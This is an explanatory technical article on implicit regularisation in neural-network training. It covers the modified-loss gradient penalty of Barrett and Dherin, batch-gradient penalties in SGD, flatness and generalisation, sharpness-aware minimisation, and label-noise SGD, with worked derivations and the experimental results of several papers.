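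When each step reduces the imbalance only slightly, training multiplies it by about exp(−h²Σr²), where the sum runs over all the steps. For small h, the number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/h, so the total effect is proportional to h, consistent with the penalty's coefficient. The effect grows faster than this between h = 0.1 and h = 0.3 because most of the shrinkage happens in the first step, where it is proportional to h².

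The formula also implies that, in this model, faster training generally comes with weaker regularisation. If the error falls slowly, the sum is larger and the final solution is flatter. A smaller imbalance in turn slows convergence, because the rate at which the error falls depends on a² + b².

### Barrett and Dherin's own experiment

Barrett and Dherin used the same model with a training input of 1 and a target of 0.6. They ran gradient descent from a = 2.8 and b = 3.5, first with a learning rate of 0.001 and then with 0.025. They also computed the modified flow for the larger rate, using very small steps to limit numerical error. Gradient descent followed the original flow at the smaller rate, but at the larger rate it took a longer path to a different solution and stayed closer to the modified flow. Across a range of learning rates, larger rates led to solutions with smaller parameters.

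By the formulas above, gradient flow from this start ends at a sharpness of 4.57, while gradient descent with h = 0.025 ends at about 4.18. The flattest solution has a sharpness of 1.2. The effect is larger than in the previous example because the shrinkage depends on the square of the error, and training starts here with an error of magnitude 9.2.

Barrett and Dherin also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, at the strength that corresponds to a learning rate of 1, while training with a learning rate of only 0.0001. This brought the parameters to the flattest region. Gradient descent could not have reached it through the implicit penalty alone, because it would diverge at a learning rate of 1.

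They also report that stronger explicit penalties lowered the error on a test example with input 0.5 and target 0.6. Every perfect fit has ab = 0.6 and predicts 0.3 for that input, so a preference among perfect fits can't explain the lower error. The experiment supports the derivation, but this model can't show whether flatter solutions generalise better.

### What the penalty has to do with flatness

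The penalty has a geometric meaning. Picture the loss as a surface above the space of parameters. At any point, the surface has a tangent plane, which makes some angle with the horizontal. Barrett and Dherin define the slope as the tangent of this angle and show that it equals ‖∇L‖. The modified loss is then

L + (h/4)·slope²

The slope is zero at every minimum, sharp or flat, so the penalty doesn't distinguish between minima directly and can only affect the path to them. At a distance ε from a minimum of sharpness S, in the most curved direction, the loss is about Sε²/2 above its minimum and the slope is about Sε. The squared slope is therefore about 2S times the excess loss, so at the same height above the minimum, the penalty is larger in a sharp valley than in a flat one.

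In the model abx with input 1, the squared slope is 2(a² + b²) times the loss at every point, and a² + b² is the sharpness once the model fits. This is why the penalty leads to flatter solutions in this model. For losses in general, Barrett and Dherin present the preference for flat minima as a prediction to test. They acknowledge that it can't hold for every surface, such as one shaped like a Mexican hat, whose minima form a ring and are all equally flat.

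### Does a larger network get a stronger penalty?

Barrett and Dherin say that the strength of the regularisation is proportional to both the learning rate and the size of the network. The second part comes from how they define the regulariser. Let p be the number of parameters. They write the penalty as λR, where

λ = hp/4,  R = ‖∇L‖²/p

R is the mean of the p squared gradient components, so λ has to contain a factor of p to compensate. The p cancels in the product λR, leaving (h/4)‖∇L‖² for a network of any size. If R were defined as a sum, λ would be h/4 regardless of network size.

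A larger network may still have larger or smaller gradients, and so a different penalty, but the derivation doesn't determine which. Barrett and Dherin defend their choice of scaling with experiments in which larger networks did better on test images. That correlation could have other causes, since changing a network's size also changes the model and its starting point.

### Where the result applies

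The penalty leaves the set of best solutions unchanged. When a model fits every example exactly, L and ∇L are both zero, so the modified loss is zero too. More generally, the gradient of the modified loss is (I + (h/2)H)∇L, which is zero wherever ∇L is. Full-batch gradient descent therefore stops at whichever solution it reaches, even if flatter ones exist. An explicit penalty on ‖θ‖² keeps pulling the parameters toward zero after the model has fitted the data.

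The penalty also does not help gradient descent escape a poor local minimum. It is zero at any local minimum of L and never negative, so that point is also a local minimum of the modified loss. Barrett and Dherin conclude that gradient descent remains trapped in the surrounding basin as long as it stays close to the modified flow.

How long it stays close depends on the learning rate, which must be "moderate" in their terms. A theorem by Hairer and Lubich puts the limit at

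h₀ = CR/M

Here R is the radius of a ball around the starting point, M is a bound on the size of the gradient inside it, and C is a constant that depends only on the numerical method. Steeper losses therefore require smaller steps. Below the limit, there is a best number of corrections to keep, which may be more than one, and a flow with that many corrections comes exponentially close to the discrete steps. Barrett and Dherin did not calculate the limit for a neural network, but argued from their experiments that moderate learning rates overlap substantially with those in common use.

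The theorem also assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, and because of the corner at zero, networks with ReLU units don't strictly satisfy this assumption. Barrett and Dherin still used them in their tests on handwritten digits.

Rudoler and colleagues used the smooth tanh function instead when they tried to recover the penalty's coefficient from trained networks. They compared single steps of full-batch gradient descent with an accurate calculation of gradient flow over the same time, and fitted the difference to a multiple of Hg. They computed the flow with a fourth-order method because smaller Euler steps would have introduced some of the error they wanted to measure. They report that their method recovers the predicted regularisation, but treat this as a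 calibration check on the method, not as evidence that the penalty explains test accuracy.

Even with the right coefficient, the first correction can miss most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow. Rosca trained neural networks with gradient descent in two experiments and, at each step, measured how far the new parameters were from the endpoints of the original flow and the modified flow. At most steps, the modified flow's endpoint was only about 10% closer than the original flow's.

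## Does the gradient penalty help trained networks generalise?

Barrett and Dherin predict that the gradient penalty lowers test error, though this need not be true even if the modified flow describes gradient descent accurately. Their argument has three steps. Larger learning rates strengthen the penalty, so training should follow paths with smaller gradients relative to the loss. These paths should lead to flatter minima, and flatter minima should have lower test error. The last step is based on earlier observations of trained networks, not on their theorem. They tested all three predictions on image classifiers.

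### The experiments on image classifiers

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They used six widths, from 50 to 1,600 units per layer, and seven learning rates, from 0.0005 to 0.5. The main runs used SGD with batches of 32, although the theory is about full-batch gradient descent. For each network that fitted every training image, they recorded R, the mean of the squared gradient components, at peak test accuracy.

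R was smaller at larger learning rates and in larger networks. Test accuracy, which ranged from about 97.4% to 98.8%, tended to rise with both. In networks with 400 units per layer, larger learning rates also led to shallower slopes. When Barrett and Dherin added random noise to the parameters, the slopes stayed shallow and these networks lost less accuracy. ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 512 and learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, also had smaller R and higher test accuracy at larger learning rates.

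The comparison between network sizes is hard to interpret because R is an average over the parameters. The largest network had 11.5 million parameters, 230 times as many as the smallest. If the two networks' gradients were equally long, R would be 230 times smaller in the largest network.

The noise test is more informative because Barrett and Dherin made the noise proportional to each parameter. It therefore affects the model abx equally at (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the second point is far sharper. So greater robustness to this noise can't come merely from a better balance between parameters such as a and b.

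### What else the learning rate changes

Raising the learning rate h has effects besides strengthening the penalty. Full-batch gradient descent can settle stably at a minimum only if the sharpness there is below 2/h. This limit is 4,000 for h = 0.0005 but only 4 for h = 0.5, so large steps rule out sharp minima whether or not a penalty moves training away from them. Raising h also changes how far training progresses in a given number of steps and, with batches of 32, strengthens the batch effect.

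Barrett and Dherin ran controls for some of these problems. They trained the 400-unit network with batch sizes from 2 to 54,000 (full batch) and found that a smaller R still went with higher test accuracy. They also acknowledged that the result depends on when the networks are compared, so they repeated the comparison after a fixed number of steps and again after a fixed training time (the number of steps multiplied by h).

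Comparing runs at the same training time is the better control, because gradient flow from the same start would reach the same point in every run. Any difference between runs must then come from the finite steps or the batches. After enough training time, the ratio of R to the loss was again smaller at larger learning rates.

But none of these comparisons holds the training loss fixed, which matters with cross-entropy. If the network classifies an example correctly with a large lead z, the loss is about e^(−z) and the gradient is about e^(−z) times the gradient of z. Dividing the squared gradient by the loss gives

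‖∇L‖²/L ≈ e^(−z)‖∇z‖²

This ratio tends to fall as the fit improves with any algorithm. At equal training times, the runs with larger learning rates also had lower losses, so their ratios could have been lower even without a bias towards shallow slopes. The gradient at the end of training is no more informative. Karakida, Takase and colleagues found in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) that ordinary SGD brought the gradient of ResNet-18 almost to zero at every learning rate they tried.

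### Adding the penalty explicitly

To separate the penalty from the other effects of the learning rate, Barrett and Dherin added it to the loss:

L(θ) + μ‖∇L(θ)‖²

The explicit penalty's coefficient μ can take any value, while the implicit penalty has μ = h/4. With the explicit penalty, the test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose by more than 12%.

They give no baseline for this figure in the text or the appendix. If they mean percentage points, the baseline was probably low. Adding 12 points to the 84.8% that Liu and colleagues got from ResNet-18 would give almost 97%. Karakida and colleagues reached only 86.3% with an exactly computed penalty and no altered copies of the training images.

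Barrett and Dherin treat the experiment as a control, since a failure to improve accuracy would have cast doubt on their explanation. The result shows that the penalty can help, but not that the implicit term caused the gains at larger learning rates, partly because an explicit penalty can be much stronger than the implicit one.

A more direct test would be to train with a tiny learning rate and an explicit gradient penalty of strength h/4, then check whether the result matches ordinary training with learning rate h. According to *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, penalising large gradients can recover the test performance of SGD, but that comparison includes the effect of batches.

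Rudoler and colleagues ran a replacement test of this kind on dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. For linear models, theory relates dropout to a penalty on the squared parameters. The team estimated the strength of such a penalty from ten networks trained with dropout, then retrained the networks with the penalty instead of dropout. Median test accuracy was 98.345% with dropout, 97.85% with the penalty and 97.86% with neither. An estimated penalty can therefore describe part of a training effect without reproducing any of its benefit.

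### Estimating the coefficient from training

To estimate the coefficient of the gradient penalty, Rudoler and colleagues used the same network widths and learning rates as Barrett and Dherin, but trained on 10,000 MNIST images with batches of 128. They selected each network at its best accuracy on a validation set separate from the test images.

From each selected network they took five full-batch steps. At each step they computed T, the difference between the displacement under gradient flow and under gradient descent, divided by h. Writing g for the gradient and H for the Hessian, the estimated coefficient is

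μ̂ = ½ · Σ⟨Hg, T⟩ / Σ‖Hg‖²

where the sums run over the five steps and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Theory predicts h/4, and they report that the estimates recover it. Networks with larger estimated coefficients, multiplied by the number of parameters, also had smaller values of R and higher test accuracy.

Agreement here is a weak test. For a quadratic loss with one parameter, the formula returns 97% of h/4 when hS = 0.1 and still returns 57% when hS = 2, where gradient descent stops converging. The comparison multiplies each coefficient by the number of parameters, so the predicted values could differ by a factor of up to about 230,000 across the grid. An error of less than a factor of two would hardly stand out. The estimate also describes single steps from an already trained network, so it can't show whether the corrections add up to better generalisation over a whole run.

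### How the calculation changes the penalty

Researchers have also developed explicit gradient penalties as a training method in their own right. The gradient of μ‖∇L‖² is 2μHg. Computing Hg exactly means differentiating through the calculation of the gradient, which is called double backpropagation. A cheaper approximation compares the gradient at θ with the gradient a little way uphill:

Hg ≈ (∇L(θ + δg) − ∇L(θ))/δ

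A downhill version uses θ − δg instead. All three agree when δ is very small, apart from rounding errors. Karakida and colleagues found that the uphill version was more than twice as fast as double backpropagation in ResNets. It also gave better test accuracy, with the best results at a fairly large δ of around 0.1:

| Test accuracy (%) | Uphill | Downhill | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
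| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, altered copies added | 81.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 |

CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each number is the best five-run average across all the settings tried. This favours the two approximate methods, which have δ to tune as well as μ, but it can't explain the gap between uphill and downhill, because both had the same number of settings. The comparison includes no network trained without a penalty, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much any of them helps.

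The model abx shows how the direction can matter. Take a target of 2 and the point (2, 0.5), where the error r is 1. With δ = 0.1, the uphill point is (1.95, 0.3), with an error of 1.415, and the downhill point is (2.05, 0.7), with an error of 0.565. If r′ is the error at the shifted point, the penalty changes the imbalance at the rate

d(a² − b²)/dt = −4μrr′(a² − b²)

The exact penalty has r in place of r′, so at this point the uphill version reduces the imbalance a little over 40% faster than the exact penalty, and the downhill version a little over 40% more slowly. In a linear model with squared error, the Hessian is the same everywhere, so the three methods are identical.

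Karakida and colleagues prove a related result for the diagonal linear networks of Woodworth and colleagues, in which a smaller starting value α leads to sparser solutions. With a small penalty, gradient flow ends where it would have ended if each weight had started from a smaller value:

α · exp(−2μ(c₀ + δc₁ + δ²c₂))

The number c₀ depends on the squared error accumulated during training, and c₁ depends on the initial error. Neither can be negative, so a small δ strengthens the effect if it is uphill (positive) and weakens it if it is downhill (negative). The proof assumes that training reaches a perfect fit and that the parameters and the accumulated loss stay bounded.

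An experiment tested this with 50 examples and 100 inputs, only some of which affected the target. At first, increasing the uphill δ made the solutions sparser and lowered the test error, but training diverged when δ became too large.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation and flooding

The uphill calculation also connects the gradient penalty with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that tries to keep the loss low throughout a small neighbourhood of the parameters. SAM moves uphill by a fixed distance ρ, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. With an explicit penalty, the full update direction is

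∇L(θ) + (2μ/δ)(∇L(θ + δg) − ∇L(θ))

If δ = 2μ, the two copies of ∇L(θ) cancel and leave only the gradient at the uphill point, as in SAM. Karakida and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR-10 close to this setting, but in diagonal linear networks a different setting worked best.

SAM behaves differently from the implicit penalty near a minimum. It moves a fixed distance ρ, so δ = ρ/‖g‖, and μ grows as the gradient shrinks. To leading order, SAM penalises ρ‖∇L‖, without the square. The gradient of this penalty is ρHg/‖g‖, which doesn't shrink with ‖g‖, whereas the gradient of the implicit penalty is (h/2)Hg, which does. Evidence that SAM improves test accuracy is therefore not direct evidence that the implicit penalty does.

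Flooding produces a gradient penalty without anyone adding one. This method keeps the training loss near a chosen level by moving uphill whenever the loss falls below it. One step up followed by one step down changes the parameters by

−h(∇L(θ + hg) − ∇L(θ)) ≈ −h²Hg

So while the loss hovers around the chosen level, such pairs of steps shrink the gradient. When Karakida and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with flooding, larger initial learning rates led to smaller final gradients, as this predicts.

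### When a gradient penalty does harm

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?*, found cases in which an explicit penalty on ‖∇L‖ increased test error. They trained vision transformers, image classifiers built from the same kind of layers as language models, in three sizes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The optimisers were Adam and the similar RMSProp. They also tried each combination with and without warmup, a common practice in which the learning rate starts low and rises gradually. The largest model had these error rates on CIFAR-10:

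| Optimiser | Warmup | Test error without penalty (%) | With penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | 18.72 | 16.11 |
| Adam | Yes | 10.83 | 12.36 |
| RMSProp | No | 20.19 | 19.06 |
| RMSProp | Yes | 15.76 | 14.97 |

Without warmup, the penalty lowered the error in all twelve combinations of model, optimiser and dataset. With warmup, it did so in eight, and in two of those the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The penalty's largest gain in the table is in a setup that warmup alone improves far more. A large gain over a poorly trained baseline may therefore be a poor guide to how much the penalty improves a well-trained network. This may apply to Barrett and Dherin's 12% gain.

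Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm to using the penalty early in training. Adam scales each parameter's step using running averages of its past gradients, and at that stage the averages cover only a few steps. The penalty makes the gradients shrink faster during this period, which makes the scaling more erratic. Their proof relies on a simplified model in which gradients are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a variance that decays exponentially. In practice, applying the penalty only after warmup avoided the damage and generally gave better results than training without a penalty. The harm therefore seems to come from the penalty's interaction with the optimiser rather than from small gradients themselves.

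### Do flat minima have lower test error?

The last step in Barrett and Dherin's argument, from flatness to low test error, is still disputed. Dinh and colleagues used a rescaling argument to prove that a network can generalise well at a sharp minimum. But they didn't show that training ever reaches such rescaled minima, so flatness could still predict test error among the minima that training does reach.

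Unlike the perfect fits of the model abx, those of the two-weight model with θ₁ = u₁² and θ₂ = u₂² make different predictions, so a preference for flatness can change the test error. With inputs (1, 2) and target 2, the perfect fits satisfy θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 2, and their sharpness is

S = 4(θ₁ + 4θ₂)

The flattest solution is (2, 0), with a sharpness of 8, and the sharpest is (0, 1), with a sharpness of 16. For the new input (1, 0), the solution (2, 0) predicts 2 and (0, 1) predicts 0. The gradient penalty pushes training towards (2, 0), because the squared gradient is 2S times the loss at every point. This helps if the target depends on the first input and hurts if it depends on the second. It also pushes training away from (0, 1), the solution with the smallest L1 norm. Karakida and colleagues' formula is consistent with this, because the effective starting value shrinks more for the weight with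 the larger input.

The preference even depends on the units of the data. Halving the second input leaves its information unchanged, but the training example becomes (1, 1) and every perfect fit has a sharpness of 8, so flatness no longer favours any of them. Whether a preference for flat minima improves generalisation therefore depends on how the parametrisation and the scale of the inputs relate to the true pattern. A gradient penalty does help in some cases. For example, *Per-Example Gradient Regularization Improves Learning Signals from Noisy Data* proves that penalising the gradient of each example improves test error under a particular model of signal and noise.

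Comparisons of large networks don't support a general rule either. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) used sharpness measures that are insensitive to certain rescalings, so Dinh and colleagues' objection is weaker against them. In modern networks, these measures correlated poorly with generalisation. They correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate, which could accompany better or worse generalisation depending on the setup. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training distribution. In experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues (2025), explicit regularisation often improved networks while making their minima sharper, which is also evidence against the rule.

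## What changes when the data are taken in batches?

Smith and colleagues derive their penalty on the batch gradients by comparing one epoch of m SGD updates with gradient flow over the same total time, mh.

### From one epoch to the batch-gradient penalty

Let gₖ and Hₖ be the gradient and Hessian of the batch loss Lₖ at the start of the epoch. Their averages over all batches are the full gradient g and the full Hessian H.

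Suppose SGD uses batch j before batch k. The update on batch j moves the parameters by −hgⱼ. This changes the gradient of batch k by about −hHₖgⱼ, and so changes the later update by h²Hₖgⱼ. Adding up all the updates gives

θₘ = θ − mhg + h² Σ Hₖgⱼ + O(m³h³)

where the sum runs over all pairs in which j comes before k. The first-order term is the same for every order of the batches, so the order matters only from the second-order term onwards.

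To average over orders, pair each one with its reverse. If j comes before k in one of them, k comes before j in the other. The average of the sum is therefore half the sum over all pairs of different batches:

½ Σⱼ≠ₖ Hₖgⱼ = ½(m²Hg − Σₖ Hₖgₖ)

The mean position after one epoch is

θ − mhg + (m²h²/2)Hg − (h²/2) Σₖ Hₖgₖ + O(m³h³)

The first three terms give the point that gradient flow on L reaches after time mh, to second order. The last sum is the mismatch. Since ∇‖gₖ‖² = 2Hₖgₖ, it equals −(h²/4)∇Σₖ‖gₖ‖². A correction to the flow has a time mh in which to produce this displacement, so its velocity must be −(h/4m)∇Σₖ‖gₖ‖². On average, then, SGD follows gradient flow on the modified loss

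L + (h/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖²

The second term is the batch-gradient penalty. With a single batch, it reduces to Barrett and Dherin's (h/4)‖∇L‖².

The terms Hₖgₖ show where the penalty comes from. Under gradient flow, all the batches act continuously, so each batch's gradient changes partly because of movement that the batch itself caused. SGD uses each batch only once per epoch, so it leaves out this self-interaction.

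### Why h/B sets the strength

The batch gradients differ from g by amounts that add up to zero, so their mean squared length splits into two parts:

(1/m) Σₖ ‖gₖ‖² = ‖g‖² + (1/m) Σₖ ‖gₖ − g‖²

The first part gives the gradient penalty of full-batch gradient descent. The second measures how much the batches disagree, and it depends on their size. Let Xᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ − ∇L be the deviation of one example's gradient from the full gradient, and let

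Γ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Xᵢ‖²

be the trace of the covariance matrix of these gradients. A batch's deviation is the average of B of the Xᵢ. Its squared length contains B squares, which average Γ, and B(B − 1) products of different deviations. Because all N deviations add up to zero, a product of two different ones averages −Γ/(N − 1). For randomly composed batches, the expected squared deviation is therefore

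(1/B²)[BΓ − B(B − 1)Γ/(N − 1)] = (Γ/B) · (N − B)/(N − 1)

and the expected modified loss is

L + (h/4)‖∇L‖² + (h/4B) · (N − B)/(N − 1) · Γ

The factor (N − B)/(N − 1) is zero for a full batch and close to 1 for small batches. With N = 50,000 examples and a batch size of B = 128, it is 0.997.

If the examples' gradients vary so much that Γ/B is far larger than ‖∇L‖², the last term dominates, and its strength depends on the ratio h/B. Training with h = 0.1 and batches of 128 then has nearly the same penalty as training with h = 0.2 and batches of 256. This agrees with the linear scaling rule, the common practice of changing the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. For very large batches, the full-gradient term dominates and the penalty's strength depends on h alone, so Smith and colleagues expect the rule to fail.

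### Gradient variance and new data

A penalty on Γ could plausibly help generalisation. An earlier derivation for two batches, *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error* (Roberts, 2018), considers one update on N training examples drawn independently of the current parameters. To first order in h, the update lowers the expected loss on new examples by h‖G‖², where G is the expected gradient. It lowers the loss on the training examples by an additional hΓ/N, because it also fits their peculiarities. So each update widens the gap between test and training loss by about hΓ/N, and SGD drifts towards parameters where the gap widens more slowly.

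The argument is simplest at the start of training. Once the parameters have adapted to the training examples, the mean gradients on training and test data also differ. Roberts acknowledges that this adds another term to the gap, and reports no experiments.

A related argument compares batches with the bootstrap, a statistical method that resamples the data to estimate how much a result would vary with different data. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025) argues that the variance of the batch gradients estimates part of the trained solution's sensitivity to replacing one training example. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected generalisation gap depends on this sensitivity and on the Hessian at the solution. The paper's bound on the sensitivity has a second part, which SGD neither estimates nor reduces.

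They tested the idea on loss functions with two parameters, each an average of 30 functions drawn with replacement from a pool of 30. In the example they plot, the training loss had a spurious minimum that was deeper and wider than the one that generalised better, but had higher gradient variance. SGD still went to the better one. Its average test loss over 100 runs was 5.33, compared with about 14 for full-batch gradient descent and about 11 for a version with added noise that didn't depend on the data. The experiment separates gradient variance from flatness, but low variance coincided with good generalisation in this landscape and need not do so in others.

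### Two batches that disagree

Full-batch gradient descent stops wherever ∇L is zero. The batch-gradient penalty can still push the parameters there, as an example with one parameter and two batches illustrates:

L₁ = (3/2)(θ − 1)²,  L₂ = ½(θ + 1)²

The batch gradients are 3(θ − 1) and θ + 1. Their average is 2θ − 1, so full-batch gradient descent ends at θ = 0.5. At that point the batch gradients are −1.5 and 1.5, which average to zero, while their squares average to 2.25.

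The penalty is (h/8)[9(θ − 1)² + (θ + 1)²], which is smallest at θ = 0.8. The minimum of the modified loss satisfies

2θ − 1 + (h/4)(10θ − 8) = 0

With h = 0.1, this gives 0.533. The exact value comes from averaging over the two batch orders. An epoch that uses the first batch and then the second turns θ into 0.63θ + 0.17, and the opposite order gives 0.63θ + 0.23. Their average, 0.63θ + 0.20, leaves θ unchanged at 0.20/0.37, or 0.541.

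| Where training settles | h = 0.1 | h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| Minimum of the batch modified loss | 0.5333 | 0.5037 |
| Exact epoch, averaged over both orders | 0.5405 | 0.5038 |

The modified loss accounts for 82% of the shift at the larger learning rate and 98% at the smaller one.

The same effect can move SGD away from a poor local minimum of L, or from a saddle point, where the loss is level but falls in some directions and rises in others. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) points out that such a point is often not stationary for the loss plus the penalty. The gradient of the penalty may also cancel the gradient of L, which stops training at a point where it would continue on L alone.

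### The order of the batches in a single run

The modified loss describes an average over orders, and a single run can behave differently. If every epoch of the example uses the first batch and then the second, θ settles at 0.459, on the opposite side of 0.5 from the average. The other fixed order gives 0.622. If the order is random in each epoch, the end-of-epoch values scatter around 0.541 with a standard deviation of 0.039, about as large as the shift from 0.5. At h = 0.01, the shift is about 3.5 times the standard deviation.

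Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, derived a modified loss for an individual run, with its actual batches in their actual order. For two updates starting from θ₀, first on L₁ and then on L₂, it is

L(θ) + (h/2)‖∇L(θ)‖² − (h/2)∇L₂(θ)·∇L₁(θ₀)

where L is the average of the two batch losses. The last term favours a large dot product between the second batch's gradient and the first batch's gradient at the starting point. Either closer alignment or longer gradients would increase this product, but the middle term works against longer ones.

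In the example, this formula predicts 0.467 and 0.600 for the two fixed orders, fairly close to the exact 0.459 and 0.622. Averaging the corrections over the two orders recovers the batch-gradient penalty. The drawback of describing a single run is that the formula contains θ₀, so every new stretch of training has its own modified loss. Rosca and Deisenroth left tests on neural networks to future work.

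A single run can also follow the average over batch orders. Smith and colleagues note that going through the batches in one order and then in reverse cancels the dependence on order, up to the third-order error.

### When the approximation applies

The derivation neglects terms of order m³h³, so it needs mh to be small and not just h. Beneventano calculated mh for typical training settings:

| Dataset | Batch size | Range of mh |
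|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32–64 | 9.4–190 |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 64 | 0.8–78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 0.004–0.36 |
| ImageNet | 256 | 4.7–470 |

ImageNet is a dataset of about 1.2 million photographs. Only the run with very large batches is clearly in the range where the approximation should be accurate. Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme, but they report that explicitly adding the penalty improved the test accuracy of image classifiers.

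Beneventano relaxes the assumption by allowing mh times the curvature to be large, though mh times the gradient must still be small. The mean path still drifts towards lower gradient variance in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but the drift is usually much weaker in strongly curved directions. In the small-step limit, the formula for the drift agrees with that of Smith and colleagues. Under this weaker assumption, however, the drift generally no longer comes from a single modified loss, so the theorem describes how SGD moves but doesn't identify where it ends.

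Under squared error, every batch gradient is zero at a perfect fit, so SGD stops there just as full-batch gradient descent does, even if flatter fits exist. This does not happen in the two-batch example because no value of θ fits both batches.

### Shuffling and sampling with replacement

The derivation also depends on shuffling, in which each example comes up once per epoch. If SGD instead draws each batch independently from the whole training set, the average of Hₖgⱼ is Hg. To second order, the mean path is then the same as that of m full-batch steps, and its modified loss contains (h/4)‖∇L‖² but not Γ. With shuffling, a batch that has already been used can't come up again in the same epoch, so later batches differ slightly from it on average, and this dependence produces the variance term. *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) similarly describes the total gradient over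 a shuffled epoch as biased, in contrast to sampling with replacement.

In the two-batch example with h = 0.1, suppose SGD picks one of the two batches at random for every update. The mean of θ settles at exactly 0.5, as in full-batch gradient descent, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the batches are shuffled each epoch instead, the mean at the ends of epochs is 0.541 and the standard deviation is 0.039. The standard deviation is much smaller with shuffling because the first-order differences between batches cancel by the end of each epoch.

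Many analyses of SGD treat the scatter as Brownian motion, the path of a particle that random forces push around. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, show that this can fail at finite learning rates even when sampling is with replacement. For a quadratic loss with one parameter, let λ be the mean curvature, ν the variance of the curvature between batches, and d the variance of the batch gradients at the minimum. The variance of the parameter settles at

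hd / (λ(2 − hλ) − hν)

The usual Brownian approximation replaces λ(2 − hλ) with 2λ. In the example, where λ = 2, ν = 1 and d = 2.25, this makes little difference at h = 0.1. But the true variance grows without limit once h reaches 0.8, while the approximation gives a finite variance for any h below 4.

For neural networks, the sampling method may affect the path SGD takes more than where it ends up. Beneventano trained a small ReLU network on synthetic data with full-batch gradient descent until it stopped at a poor local minimum, then continued from there with each kind of SGD, using batches of one or two examples. Shuffled SGD escaped sooner and oscillated less, but both kinds reached a global minimum.

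Lan and colleagues write that SGD with replacement "analogously" penalises Γ/B. That does not follow from the derivation by Smith and colleagues, because the variance term disappears from the mean path when the draws are independent. Sampling with replacement can still produce a similar penalty through the scatter of the parameters, most clearly in training with label noise.

### What label noise does after a perfect fit

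Label noise means adding a fresh random error to the training labels at every update. For squared error, SGD replaces each label yᵢ with yᵢ + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance σ². Even after the model's output fᵢ equals the original label yᵢ for every example, the gradient for example i is −ε∇fᵢ rather than zero, so the parameters keep moving.

If the loss is ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)², the Hessian at a perfect fit is the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. Its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, is the average of ‖∇fᵢ‖². The gradient variance is σ² times this trace, so the variance penalty becomes

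(h/4B)Γ = (hσ²/4B) · tr ∇²L

This now distinguishes between perfect fits and favours those with low total curvature.

The noise averages to zero, so it is not obvious why the parameters should drift in any direction. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain it by separating motion across a valley of perfect fits from motion along it. Suppose the valley has curvature S in one direction across it. The noise pushes the parameters away from the bottom and the gradient pulls them back, until their displacement has a variance of about hσ²/2B. At that distance, the average loss is

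½S · hσ²/2B = hσ²S/4B

This average is lower where S is lower, so the gradient has a small component along the valley, towards its flatter parts. This component comes from the interaction between the noise, which has no preferred direction, and the changing curvature.

In the model abx, the drift occurs because each update multiplies the imbalance, a² − b², by 1 − h²r². Without label noise, r is zero at a perfect fit and the imbalance stays fixed. With label noise, r² averages slightly more than σ². For h = 0.01 and σ = 1, the imbalance shrinks by about 0.01% per update, so it takes roughly 7,000 updates to halve. At half the learning rate, it would take about four times as many. Li and colleagues prove in general that the limiting drift takes a number of steps proportional to 1/h².

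Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) had identified the penalty first, in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They proved that, under label noise, a perfect fit attracts nearby parameters only if it is a local minimum of the average ‖∇fᵢ‖² among the perfect fits. In one experiment, they recovered a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements, starting from the identity matrix rather than near zero. Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without the noise and fell to zero with it, though much more slowly than training error. The noise therefore removed the need for the near-zero start that Gunasekar and colleagues had used.

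The same is true of sparse regression with Woodworth and colleagues' diagonal linear networks, where low total curvature corresponds to a small weighted L1 norm. Li and colleagues prove that SGD with label noise can therefore learn a sparse relationship from few examples however large its starting weights are, whereas gradient descent needs small starting weights.

These results hold as the learning rate becomes very small or close to a particular solution. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, allow larger steps, up to a fixed margin below 2/S. Each eigenvalue λ of the Hessian then contributes

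(hσ²/B) · (λ/4 + hλ²/16 + h²λ³/48 + …)

to the penalty. When h is small, only the first term matters and the penalty depends on the trace. As h approaches 2/S, the largest eigenvalue increasingly dominates.

They also tested whether label noise could improve networks that already fitted their training data but generalised poorly. They started ResNet-18 from two perfect fits to the CIFAR-10 training set. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The other came from Liu and colleagues' method of training on random labels first, and had 48%. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at either one. With 20% label noise, the first network matched the test accuracy of SGD from a random start, and the second came within 1% of it. Test accuracy rose as the trace of the Hessian fell.

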